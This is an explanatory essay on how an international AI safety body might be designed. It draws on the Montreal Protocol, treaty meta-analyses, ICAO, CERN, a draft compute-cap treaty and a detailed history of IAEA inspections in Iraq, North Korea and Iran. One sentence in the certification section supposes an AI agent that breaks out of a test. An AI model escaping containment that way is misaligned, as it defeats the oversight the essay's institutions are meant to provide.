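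The equivalent for AI would be to deny chips, cloud computing and access to models to countries that stayed out of the treaty. This might work for chips, because they are physical goods and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. It would do little to restrict a model that anyone can download, because the file does not pass through customs.

Ozone was easier to regulate by treaty than AI is likely to be, for two reasons. First, DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came to support international limits as it developed substitutes to sell, whereas a company that gives up a frontier model has no obvious replacement. Second, scientists could detect violations by sampling the air, which would not reveal an AI training run. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, though production should have ended, and they used air samples from South Korea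 and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again.

The protocol does have some staff, with a small secretariat in Nairobi and a separate team in Montreal for the fund. None of them can enter a factory, but states have delegated real power to the meeting of the parties, which can impose a stricter limit on a state that voted against it. For anyone who opposes a standing AI body on grounds of sovereignty, this voting rule deserves at least as much scrutiny as a team of inspectors.

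Framework conventions can also stall. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992 and its first protocol, at Kyoto, in 1997, but Kyoto took effect only in 2005. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. The UN's work on computer security has been no faster. According to the Indian Express article, a UN group of experts began that work in 2004 and produced 11 voluntary norms for states in 2015. The permanent UN mechanism that now continues the work is still non-binding. The article concludes that such a long process cannot keep up with AI. The Montreal Protocol took effect less than four years after the Vienna Convention, but even four years is a long time in AI. GPT-4 was three and a half years old when Balakrishnan gave his speech.

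### What studies of other treaties have found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* is a 2022 paper by Steven Hoffman and colleagues in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They tried to avoid relying on hand-picked examples of successful or failed treaties by searching across fields for quantitative studies of what treaties had changed. They found 224 and statistically combined the results of the 82 higher-quality studies in a meta-analysis.

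"International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects", a 2022 meta-analysis, found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. In other fields, including security, human rights and the environment, enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that showed potential to make treaties more effective. The treaties that worked seemed to do so more by changing what governments regarded as normal behaviour than through slow legal processes.

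This is bad news for an AI safety treaty that consists of general duties and annual meetings, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title implies. Governments choose which treaties to join, so members and non-members differ in other ways too, and no statistical correction fully removes that problem. Comparing the two groups can also miss a treaty's greatest successes, because if nearly every country joins and changes its behaviour, as happened with CFCs, hardly any are left for comparison. Arms control is especially hard to study this way because there are few treaties and governments keep much of the data secret. The finding on enforcement is also uncertain because states may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to obey.

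A treaty can also be enforced without a standing body. National customs officers enforced the Montreal Protocol's trade bans, and under New START, if one side breached the treaty, the other could stop complying. The United States and China could write similar penalties into an AI treaty, for example by making access to advanced chips depend on allowing inspections. The United States would first have to be willing to sell China those chips. In November, with no treaty in place, it was tightening its restrictions on them, which leaves it less to withhold as a penalty.

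## What would a standing AI body add, and what would it risk?

A standing body adds permanent staff who keep working on an agreement when its members aren't meeting. They can collect evidence, propose new thresholds, carry out inspections, help settle disputes and call governments together in a crisis. Much of this requires only a budget and a mandate to publish. States have to delegate real power for the staff to enter data centres or change binding rules, and the sovereignty objection is mostly about powers like these. A body may also be slow, hard to fix if its founders designed it badly, and open to influence from the companies it oversees.

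### What permanent staff can do

The best-known body for gathering evidence is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988. It reviews published research rather than doing its own. Governments nominate the scientists, who work unpaid. For one recent report, Ho and colleagues note, 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers. Government delegates approve each report's summary line by line, which is laborious but makes it awkward for a government to dispute the findings later.

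A full round of IPCC reports takes about seven years, and seven years ago OpenAI had only just released the full version of GPT-2. The UN's AI panel avoids this delay by reporting every year, but it has less to work with than climate scientists do. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new AI bodies and reports two doubts about copying the IPCC. Governments had cooperated on climate assessments for almost two decades before they founded it, and researchers who study digital technology often cannot get the data they need. Permanent staff could negotiate confidential access with developers, but they could require it only if states gave them that power.

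The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has a useful procedure for updating thresholds. Its Council of 36 states adopts technical standards by a two-thirds vote, and a standard takes effect unless a majority of all members object. A state that will not comply must notify ICAO of the difference, so pilots and other governments know where the rules diverge. AI thresholds would need frequent changes. At the threefold yearly gain in training efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite, a limit of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have to drop to about 5.6 × 10²⁵ within two years. Staff who continually tested new models could at least tell governments when the limit was out of date.

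International inspectors can report to every member of an agreement, and they do not have to start with data centres. A former chief of staff of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, writes in IPS Journal that an AI body should have an independent technical arm like the one for the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention. That arm assesses how each country enforces the convention, and members approve its reports by "consensus minus one", so the country under review cannot block them. In 2006 Britain dropped an investigation into a defence company's sales to Saudi Arabia. The anti-bribery arm could not reopen the case, but it publicly criticised British law for years, and Parliament passed a much stricter Bribery Act in 2010.

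Disputes are harder to handle. When one member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) complains about another, a panel issues a ruling that takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The loser can appeal, and if it still does not comply, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate with tariffs. This worked fairly well for two decades, until the United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, accusing the appeal judges of exceeding their mandate. Since December 2019 the appeal body has had too few members to hear a case, so a government that loses can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing.

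In a crisis, giving one official limited authority can save time. The head of the World Health Organization (WHO) may declare an international health emergency after consulting a committee of experts. In July 2022 he declared one over mpox although the committee's members opposed it nine to six. The declaration carried only non-binding recommendations, which is probably why states let one person make it. The International Energy Agency, which industrialised countries founded in 1974 after the Arab oil embargo, places stronger obligations on its members. They must hold oil stocks equal to 90 days of net imports, and in a shortage they can agree to release some together, as they did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Because they had agreed in advance to hold stocks, they had oil to release when the crisis came. An AI treaty could similarly commit every member in advance to suspending comparable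 training runs for thirty days while experts tested any model that crossed a capability threshold.

The table separates what staff could do with a mandate to report from what would require delegated power.

| Function | With staff and a mandate to report | With delegated power |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | Review published work and whatever developers volunteer | Demand test results or access to unreleased models |
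| Updating thresholds | Publish a recommended figure | Set a figure that binds states, or binds them unless they object |
| Inspecting | Review national regulators that agree to it | Enter data centres under standing permission |
| Settling disputes | Mediate and publish findings of fact | Issue rulings that bind the losing state |
| Responding to a crisis | Issue a warning and call a meeting | Order a developer to stop |

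Delegating inspection to a standing body would add the most, because a government that is breaking an agreement will not invite inspectors in. Delegating the power to set thresholds would add the next most, because governments could ignore a recommendation and keep the old threshold. A binding court seems the least necessary, because the United States has disabled the one it already belonged to, and a state can respond to a breach by suspending its own compliance. An AI body could also manage without the power to stop a developer. National governments already have that power, as the American directive to Anthropic showed in June, and other countries mostly lack early and credible warning. The body would need the power itself only if a government received a warning and did nothing.

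### From four designs to seven

In 2023 Ho and colleagues sketched four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert agreement on risks and benefits, much as the IPCC does for climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards and help countries apply them. It might also check compliance, through methods ranging from self-reporting to inspections of large data centres. A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced systems and give poorer countries access to them. An AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together to work on making models reliable and harder to misuse.

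The UN's Scientific Panel is a close successor to the commission, and the Finnish-Norwegian call asks for something like the governance organization. The other two designs have no equally clear successor, and both face a problem that Ho and colleagues identified. An organisation that spreads powerful general-purpose models to help poor countries may also give more people the means to misuse them. Ho and colleagues suggest that states could make access conditional on joining a safety regime, so that the collaborative would reward countries for accepting inspections.

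The model for the safety project is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that twelve countries founded in 1954. CERN shows that governments can share the cost of a machine that none of them would build alone, with each paying roughly in proportion to its national income. It has no power over other laboratories. Its convention bars work for military purposes and requires it to publish its results. Publication would be unwise for research that shows how to remove a model's safeguards.

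Another difference is that private companies already own the best machines for AI. A safety project would need their models, and Ho and colleagues expect developers to worry that visiting researchers could copy the weights. But Ho and colleagues point out that outsiders can run many tests through an ordinary online connection, and that scientists who study a model's inner workings need the weights but could often use an older model. They also fear that the project would draw safety researchers away from the companies where the dangerous work happens. The European Commission took up the CERN comparison when it launched the RAISE pilot in November 2025, but RAISE pools resources for scientists who use AI and has little to do with safety.

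Maas and Villalobos sort the proposals into seven models. Four correspond roughly to the designs of Ho and colleagues: scientific assessment, enforcement of restrictions, joint research and distribution of benefits. The other three are forums where governments reach political agreement, such as the G20; bodies that coordinate national regulation, such as ICAO; and bodies that respond to emergencies, such as the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's banks and markets. The finer division matters because coordination and enforcement need very different powers. Member states can keep nearly all of their own powers under ICAO, whereas a body that enforces a ban must be able to find violations that a government is hiding.

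A new organisation is only one of five approaches that Maas and Villalobos describe. Governments could also rely on domestic laws with effects abroad, apply existing international law, give AI duties to existing organisations, or invent something without a precedent. They caution that people who model new bodies on old ones often underestimate how much has changed since states founded the old ones. The United States has been moving from treaties to non-binding agreements, and states in general extend existing institutions more often than they build new ones. Maas says new bodies still tend to resemble old ones, partly because copying saves negotiators time and reduces their uncertainty.

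### Certifying the regulators

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a way to make standards bite without sending inspectors into companies. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), they describe an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than firms. The process would run as follows:

1. Member states agree on minimum standards for national oversight of AI.
2. The organisation audits each country's regulator to see whether its laws and enforcement meet them.
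3. Members ban imports of products that rely on AI from countries that fail.
4. Members may also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips and other inputs.

Civil aviation already works in a similar way. In 2015 ICAO auditors found serious faults in how Thailand's aviation authority certified its airlines. ICAO had no power to ground airlines, but Japan and South Korea, acting under their own laws, stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand set up a new regulator and recertified its airlines, and ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017.

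This design should appeal to people who worry about sovereignty, because an American company would answer only to an American regulator, under laws written by Congress. Governments would delegate fairly little to the organisation, only the right to audit a regulator and publish a verdict.

Barring imports from countries that fail an audit would work less well for AI than for aviation. Japanese officials can turn away a Thai airliner when it lands in Tokyo, but a model can cross a border as a file. Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether engineers in an uncertified country had used AI to design a car. And an import ban does nothing about a model that causes harm before its developer sells anything, such as an agent that breaks out of a test. The hardest case would be a failing grade for the United States, since few governments would cut their companies off from American AI because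 an auditor had found fault with a US agency. Maas also notes that states may see too little benefit in taking part in bodies of this type.

### A council of two

The most detailed recent design comes from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. A shorter draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had already proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development. In 2025 Scher and colleagues turned the idea into fifteen articles with commentary. Their draft sets these limits:

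- No state may allow a new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP are subject to monitoring and may use only approved techniques. The main text also requires advance approval, while the commentary asks only for reporting.
- Further training of models that existed before the agreement may not exceed 10²³ FLOP.
- Smaller runs are free of supervision.

The ceiling is so low that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025. States would also have to move every cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s running at full speed need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so nobody could quickly train a prohibited model on a single cluster small enough to go unmonitored.

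Better training methods would weaken these limits too. If the threefold yearly improvement continued, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 10²² in a little over four years. The draft therefore restricts research on more efficient training and better AI chips, and proposes interviewing researchers and placing auditors inside some organisations. This would delegate far more power than permission to count chips, because officials would have to decide which scientific ideas people may work on.

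An Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body would run the agreement. The council would start with only two members, the United States and China, and would act by consensus. The technical body would sit under the council and would keep registers of chips, coordinate monitoring and revise the thresholds, and either council member could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the technical body's director-general could make a change that lasted thirty days.

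The United States or China could also block an inspection of its own sites, because Scher and colleagues' proposal requires the council's consensus for a challenge inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless the convention's council votes to stop it. The proposal shortens the delay before an inspection from the convention's maximum of 108 hours to 24, but that helps little if the suspect can refuse. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely heavily on their own intelligence services, and they require the technical body to share everything it learns with both. Between the two countries, the arrangement would be close to a bilateral treaty with a shared staff.

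For every country except the two council members, the agreement would be a very strong transnational governing structure. Those two could amend it by themselves, and the amendment would bind countries such as Norway or India, which would have no vote. A country leaving the agreement would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. As a last resort, any party could use sabotage or military force against a state it credibly suspected of building superintelligence, and the council would review the action afterwards. Other states could join the council later if its members agreed.

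Scher and colleagues defend the small council as faster and as a fair reflection of who leads in AI. They admit that their plan would give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets and impose costs on industry. They also admit that governments lack the political will for it today, so they describe a staged version that starts with transparency measures as well. Their case depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10%, as they invite readers to suppose, might accept a council of two, but someone who puts it at one in a million would see two great powers giving themselves control of a technology.

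### One body or a network

Before the current wave of proposals, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp set out the general arguments for and against centralisation in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They found that a single organisation has advantages in efficiency and political power. A small country can more easily afford to send experts to one forum than to ten, and a strong central body can hold its own against trade or security organisations with other priorities. But they warned that a central body may be slow and brittle, and that it is difficult to combine broad participation with strict rules.

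World trade shows that international institutions can be both slow and fragile. In 1947, twenty-three countries finished their first round of tariff negotiations in about seven months, while the Uruguay Round, with 123 participants, took more than seven years. The collapse of the WTO's appeals system shows how much damage one powerful member can do when everyone depends on the same institution.

A single body would also let companies concentrate their lobbying in one place. After the 2009 flu pandemic, the medical journal BMJ reported that drug companies had paid some of the experts who helped write WHO guidance on stockpiling antiviral drugs. An outside review later found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised how the WHO handled conflicts of interest. Such conflicts could be worse in AI, where many of the people who understand frontier models work or have worked for the developers.

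In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) argues against any central authority. He points out that no single body runs the internet. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes technical standards, regional registries allocate addresses, and ICANN coordinates domain names. After a self-copying program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the network in 1988, countries and companies built their own emergency teams, and in 1990 they formed an association called FIRST to share what they knew. He proposes a similar network for AI, in which national institutes test models using comparable methods and pass on warnings. An evaluator in Nairobi might catch problems with language or public services that one in Silicon Valley would miss.

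Much of this could begin soon. In July 2026 the Atlantic Council made a similar case for a federation of safety institutes that would report incidents in a common format, and argued that technical cooperation need not wait for a political agreement. Whatever else they build, countries also need their own experts. Without them, a government could not judge an international inspector's report and would depend on the agency instead of on companies.

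But the internet comparison leaves out why companies follow internet standards. A company that ignored them could not connect to anyone else, so companies comply out of self-interest and nobody has to check. A developer that skips a safety test faces no such penalty and may get its model to market sooner. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet, which also weakens his argument, because a central inspectorate would need to cover only a few companies.

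The internet's institutions also avoid compulsion on principle. When Ukraine asked ICANN in 2022 to revoke Russia's domain names, ICANN refused, saying its role did not include punishing anyone. That restraint protects users from political interference, but an AI governance network that followed the same principle could not stop a reckless training run.

The article in IPS Journal criticises the UN for dividing responsibility for AI among several agencies, because "when everyone is in charge, no one is". It proposes a body with its own budget, mandatory risk registers and an emergency mechanism, and argues that governments can create one quickly when they focus on the job to be done. But one of its own examples, the 2021 agreement on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, unravelled, it says, after President Trump withdrew the United States. The article also raises a membership problem that any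 design has to solve. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, works because its members have similar jobs at home, whereas few countries have an official in charge of AI, let alone one who can investigate a company.

The Financial Action Task Force shows that a loose organisation can sometimes compel countries to act. The G7 countries set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no founding treaty, its recommendations are not legally binding, and officials from other countries carry out its reviews. But it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks treat business there as risky. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that a listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's annual output. Pakistan tightened many of its laws during four years on one list and came off it in October 2022.

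The Financial Action Task Force's lists of countries with weak financial controls put uneven pressure on governments. In 2016 the task force found serious gaps in American rules on identifying who owns companies, yet it has never listed the United States, whose currency and banks give the lists much of their force. An AI network that relied on access to chips and cloud services would probably have the same weakness. It could push a middle power to adopt safety testing, but it would put little pressure on the two countries with the most dangerous models.

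*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) combines the two approaches. It proposes a treaty under which a network of national safety institutes would oversee audits of the largest models and have the authority to pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This would use existing expertise and avoid a new headquarters, but it would still require delegation. If each institute could pause only its own country's companies, the United States would have to trust a Chinese institute to stop a Chinese training run. If the network could overrule a national institute, it would in effect be an international regulator.

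## How does the IAEA work, and what has it achieved?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the usual model for an AI inspectorate, keeps good track of civilian nuclear material where a government declares it and lets inspectors in. Its record of finding what governments hide is mixed, and it cannot stop them. Only other governments can do that, alone or through the UN Security Council, and they have often disagreed about whether to act. The agency is also much weaker than the body the United States first proposed.

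### The plan for international ownership

In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, the US government set up a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led its expert advisers. The plan they completed that March was based on the view that inspection alone would not be enough (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021).

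Under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, a UN Atomic Development Authority would own all uranium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could run only safer facilities, under licence. A national enrichment plant would be a breach whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to guess a government's intentions. The authority would also spread its plants across several countries, so that if the scheme collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, no country would be far ahead.

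President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal at the UN in June 1946, and Baruch made it tougher. He promised violators "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and wanted to stop any country from using its Security Council veto to escape it. His version also returned mining and refining to private companies. It began with a survey of uranium and other resources in the Soviet Union, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. The Americans could have learned what the Soviet Union had and then withdrawn from the plan.

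Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that all countries destroy their atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect. Only the United States had any at the time. Each government would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. In December, ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, so it went no further.

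Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them what to bomb. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb by then and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Many officials in Washington wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the larger Soviet army and expected the American monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1948 that comparing Soviet with American industry was like comparing an oxcart with an automobile. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb the next year. Historians have had less evidence of Moscow's reasoning than of Washington's.

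Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto. The columnist Walter Lippmann and others objected that the veto hardly mattered, because if one great power broke the treaty, the others could respond, even with war, whatever the Security Council decided. They had a good point about great powers, but a veto matters more when a great power uses it to protect a smaller country, as Russia and China can now do for Iran.

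### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In December 1953, when the Soviet Union and Britain both had the bomb, President Eisenhower proposed a scheme to the UN General Assembly that became known as Atoms for Peace. Countries with nuclear material would give some of it to a new agency, which would distribute it for electricity, medicine and farming. The agency would help countries acquire nuclear technology and check how they used it, whereas the Acheson-Lilienthal authority would have kept dangerous technology out of national hands.

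The agency's founding treaty, its Statute, took effect in July 1957. Under it, the agency helps countries with peaceful nuclear technology in return for inspection, and must ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its help for military purposes. The store of nuclear fuel that Eisenhower proposed never became important, because governments sold reactors and uranium directly to each other.

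Critics of this bargain say it gave countries skills and equipment that they could later use for weapons. Their best example is India, which made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that the IAEA had no right to inspect.

At first the agency's inspectors could check only particular reactors or shipments that a country had agreed to submit. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in March 1970, greatly expanded their work. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and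 the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

About 190 states have joined the NPT. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and all three have nuclear weapons. Many members without nuclear weapons complain that the five recognized nuclear powers have done too little to keep their promise to pursue disarmament, since all five still have nuclear weapons more than fifty years after the treaty took effect.

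### Who runs the agency

The IAEA has about 180 member states, which meet each September as the General Conference. The conference approves the budget and elects 22 of the 35 countries on the Board of Governors. The outgoing Board chooses the other 13, mostly for their advanced nuclear technology, so countries with large nuclear industries nearly always have a seat. The Board decides safeguards matters, usually by a simple majority, and no country has a veto.

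The Director General, currently Rafael Grossi of Argentina, runs a staff of about 2,500 in Vienna and elsewhere. The regular budget has been a little over €400 million a year in the mid-2020s, and the United States pays about a quarter of it. Somewhat more than a third of the budget goes to safeguards, which include a few hundred inspectors covering well over a thousand sites. The rest of the staff work in areas such as reactor safety, cancer treatment and crop research.

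### How inspectors keep count

An NPT member without nuclear weapons signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The government declares its nuclear material and facilities, then reports any changes. Inspectors compare these reports with the facility operator's records, count and weigh containers, and measure a sample of the contents. Between visits, they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

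The basic calculation resembles a shop's stocktaking:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − measured closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships out 30 kg, it should have 220 kg. If the operator finds only 217 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen the plutonium, but it may also be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be wrong.

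How much this matters depends on what the agency calls a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb. That is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, and uranium counts as highly enriched once that share reaches 20%. These amounts are not strict minimums, since the 8 kg figure includes an allowance for manufacturing waste and the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

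The method is much less reliable at large plants. In a plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an error of 1% is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors there therefore also watch the process continuously with cameras and instruments. The agency aims to detect a missing significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, because a country that had prepared in advance could turn it into a bomb in weeks.

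Counting declared material can't reveal a plant that a government never declared, so in 1997 the agency adopted a model Additional Protocol, which is now in force in more than 140 countries. It requires governments to report uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and research on the nuclear fuel cycle even if it uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic particles, which can reveal enrichment years after the equipment has gone. The protocol is voluntary, so a country that wants to hide something can decline to sign it.

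Governments have some say in who inspects them. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, as its agreement allowed, although Grossi condemned the decision.

### From a discrepancy to the Security Council

A finding passes through several hands before anyone can impose a penalty:

1. Inspectors notice something that doesn't fit, and the agency asks the government to explain. This can go on for years.
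2. If the answers are inadequate, the Director General reports to the Board.
3. The Board votes on whether the country has broken its safeguards agreement and calls on it to put things right.
4. The Board reports the breach to all the agency's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.
5. The Security Council can order the country to comply, impose sanctions or authorise force. This takes nine votes out of fifteen and no veto by a permanent member.

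Governments decide from the third step onwards. Under the Statute, the Board "shall report" a breach, but in practice it has considerable discretion over what counts as reportable and when to report it, as ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) explains. The Security Council's five permanent members are also the five states that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons.

The IAEA has no part in many nuclear decisions. National regulators license reactors and can shut them down, while the agency's safety standards are mostly advice. Its inspectors cannot enter a country without an agreement, and even with one they cannot force their way into a site. The agency does not disarm the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. Those states voluntarily let it inspect some civilian sites, and the United States can exclude others on national-security grounds.

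### Iraq, South Africa and North Korea

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors visited its main nuclear complex at Tuwaitha about twice a year. They found nothing wrong with the material Iraq had declared. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in other buildings at the complex, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter, and at secret sites elsewhere. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also planned to take highly enriched fuel from its declared reactors and build a bomb between two inspections. American bombing in January 1991 interrupted the work.

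The agency learned how large Iraq's nuclear programme was only after the war. The Security Council had ordered Iraq to let inspectors go anywhere and to give up its weapons programmes, and it was able to do so because Iraq had just been defeated. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Over the next few years the agency destroyed or removed what it found. Its powers in Iraq were the strongest it has ever had, and they came from the Council rather than from Iraq's safeguards agreement.

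Twelve years later the inspectors were right about Iraq, but their finding did not prevent a war. In March 2003 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded two weeks later and also found no such programme.

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret during the 1970s and 1980s. It had not joined the NPT, so the IAEA had no right to look for them and did not discover them. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme in 1989, and technicians had dismantled the bombs by the time South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991. De Klerk told the public about them only in March 1993.

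Inspectors then had to check whether South Africa had kept any material back. They used years of operating records from its enrichment plant to estimate how much highly enriched uranium it could have produced, and compared that with the amount the government had declared. South Africa let them visit places they asked to see, whether or not it had listed them. The agency found no reason to think the declaration was incomplete. South Africa alone decided to disarm, but without the inspectors other countries would have had little reason to believe it had done so.

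The agency caught a false declaration by North Korea early on. In 1992, North Korea told the agency that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Separated plutonium slowly produces another element, americium, so chemists can estimate when the separation happened. The agency's samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium on several occasions over three years, so it could have had more than it admitted.

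In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The agency's Board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council, which in May only called on the country to reconsider, with China abstaining. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, and in 1994 agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years.

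That deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006. The Board had reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006. Detection had worked well, but the governments with the power to act did not agree on how to respond.

### Iran

In 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz that the agency had not found. Inspectors then uncovered years of undeclared work, and the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed a series of sanctions when it refused, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. Under a 2015 deal, Iran accepted closer inspection and a 3.67% limit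 on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The agency repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits until President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018. Iran began to exceed them in 2019.

The IAEA estimated that by June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. At 60%, that amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* likewise reports that it would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

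Inspectors had also spent years asking about uranium particles found at sites Iran had never declared. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (May 2025) linked three of the sites to an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. On 12 June the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against the finding, DW reported. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined.

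Iran suspended cooperation with the agency later that month. In September 2025 it agreed in Cairo on steps towards resuming inspections at the bombed sites, but it cancelled the arrangement after the Board passed another critical resolution in November, according to *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025). The Board lost access by criticising Iran, but if it had said nothing, other countries might have concluded that they could safely ignore inspectors' questions.

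The Board three times put off reporting Iran to the UN Security Council. On 9 September 2026, fifteen months after its finding of non-compliance, it voted 23 to 3 to do so, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight countries abstaining. Russia and China could not block the report at the Board, but they can veto any new penalty in the Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility", according to AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

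Governments had already found one way around the veto. Under the Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, if a party to the deal reported a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Their return needed no vote, so no permanent member could veto it, and any of them could ensure it by vetoing continued suspension. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. Iran, Russia and China say the three countries had no legal right to use it, and the restored sanctions have not led Iran to reopen the bombed sites to inspectors.

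Iran's foreign ministry blames the country's alleged breach on the American and Israeli attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks cannot explain the Board's original finding, which came before the bombing and concerned much older uranium traces. They better explain why Iran has kept inspectors away since. Iran's mission in Vienna also argues, in a note carried by the Iranian news agency Mehr, that Iran's safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime. In 1946, the Soviet government feared that inspections would help an enemy choose targets. Israel and the United States did bomb sites that inspectors had been visiting, though they had their own intelligence on Iran.

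The agency's inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but no other Iranian facility. Two months later the agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Before the war, governments debating Iran's uranium had an estimate precise to a tenth of a kilogram. The agency now believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site but cannot verify this.

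### How much credit the agency deserves

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The IAEA is not the only reason. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon weapons programmes in the 1970s. Exporters of nuclear equipment also tightened their rules after India's test.

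No country is known to have built a bomb by secretly diverting material under comprehensive safeguards. The countries that got the bomb after 1970 stayed outside the NPT or, like North Korea, left it. This record may mean that safeguards made cheating with declared material too risky, but it may also mean that few members wanted to try.

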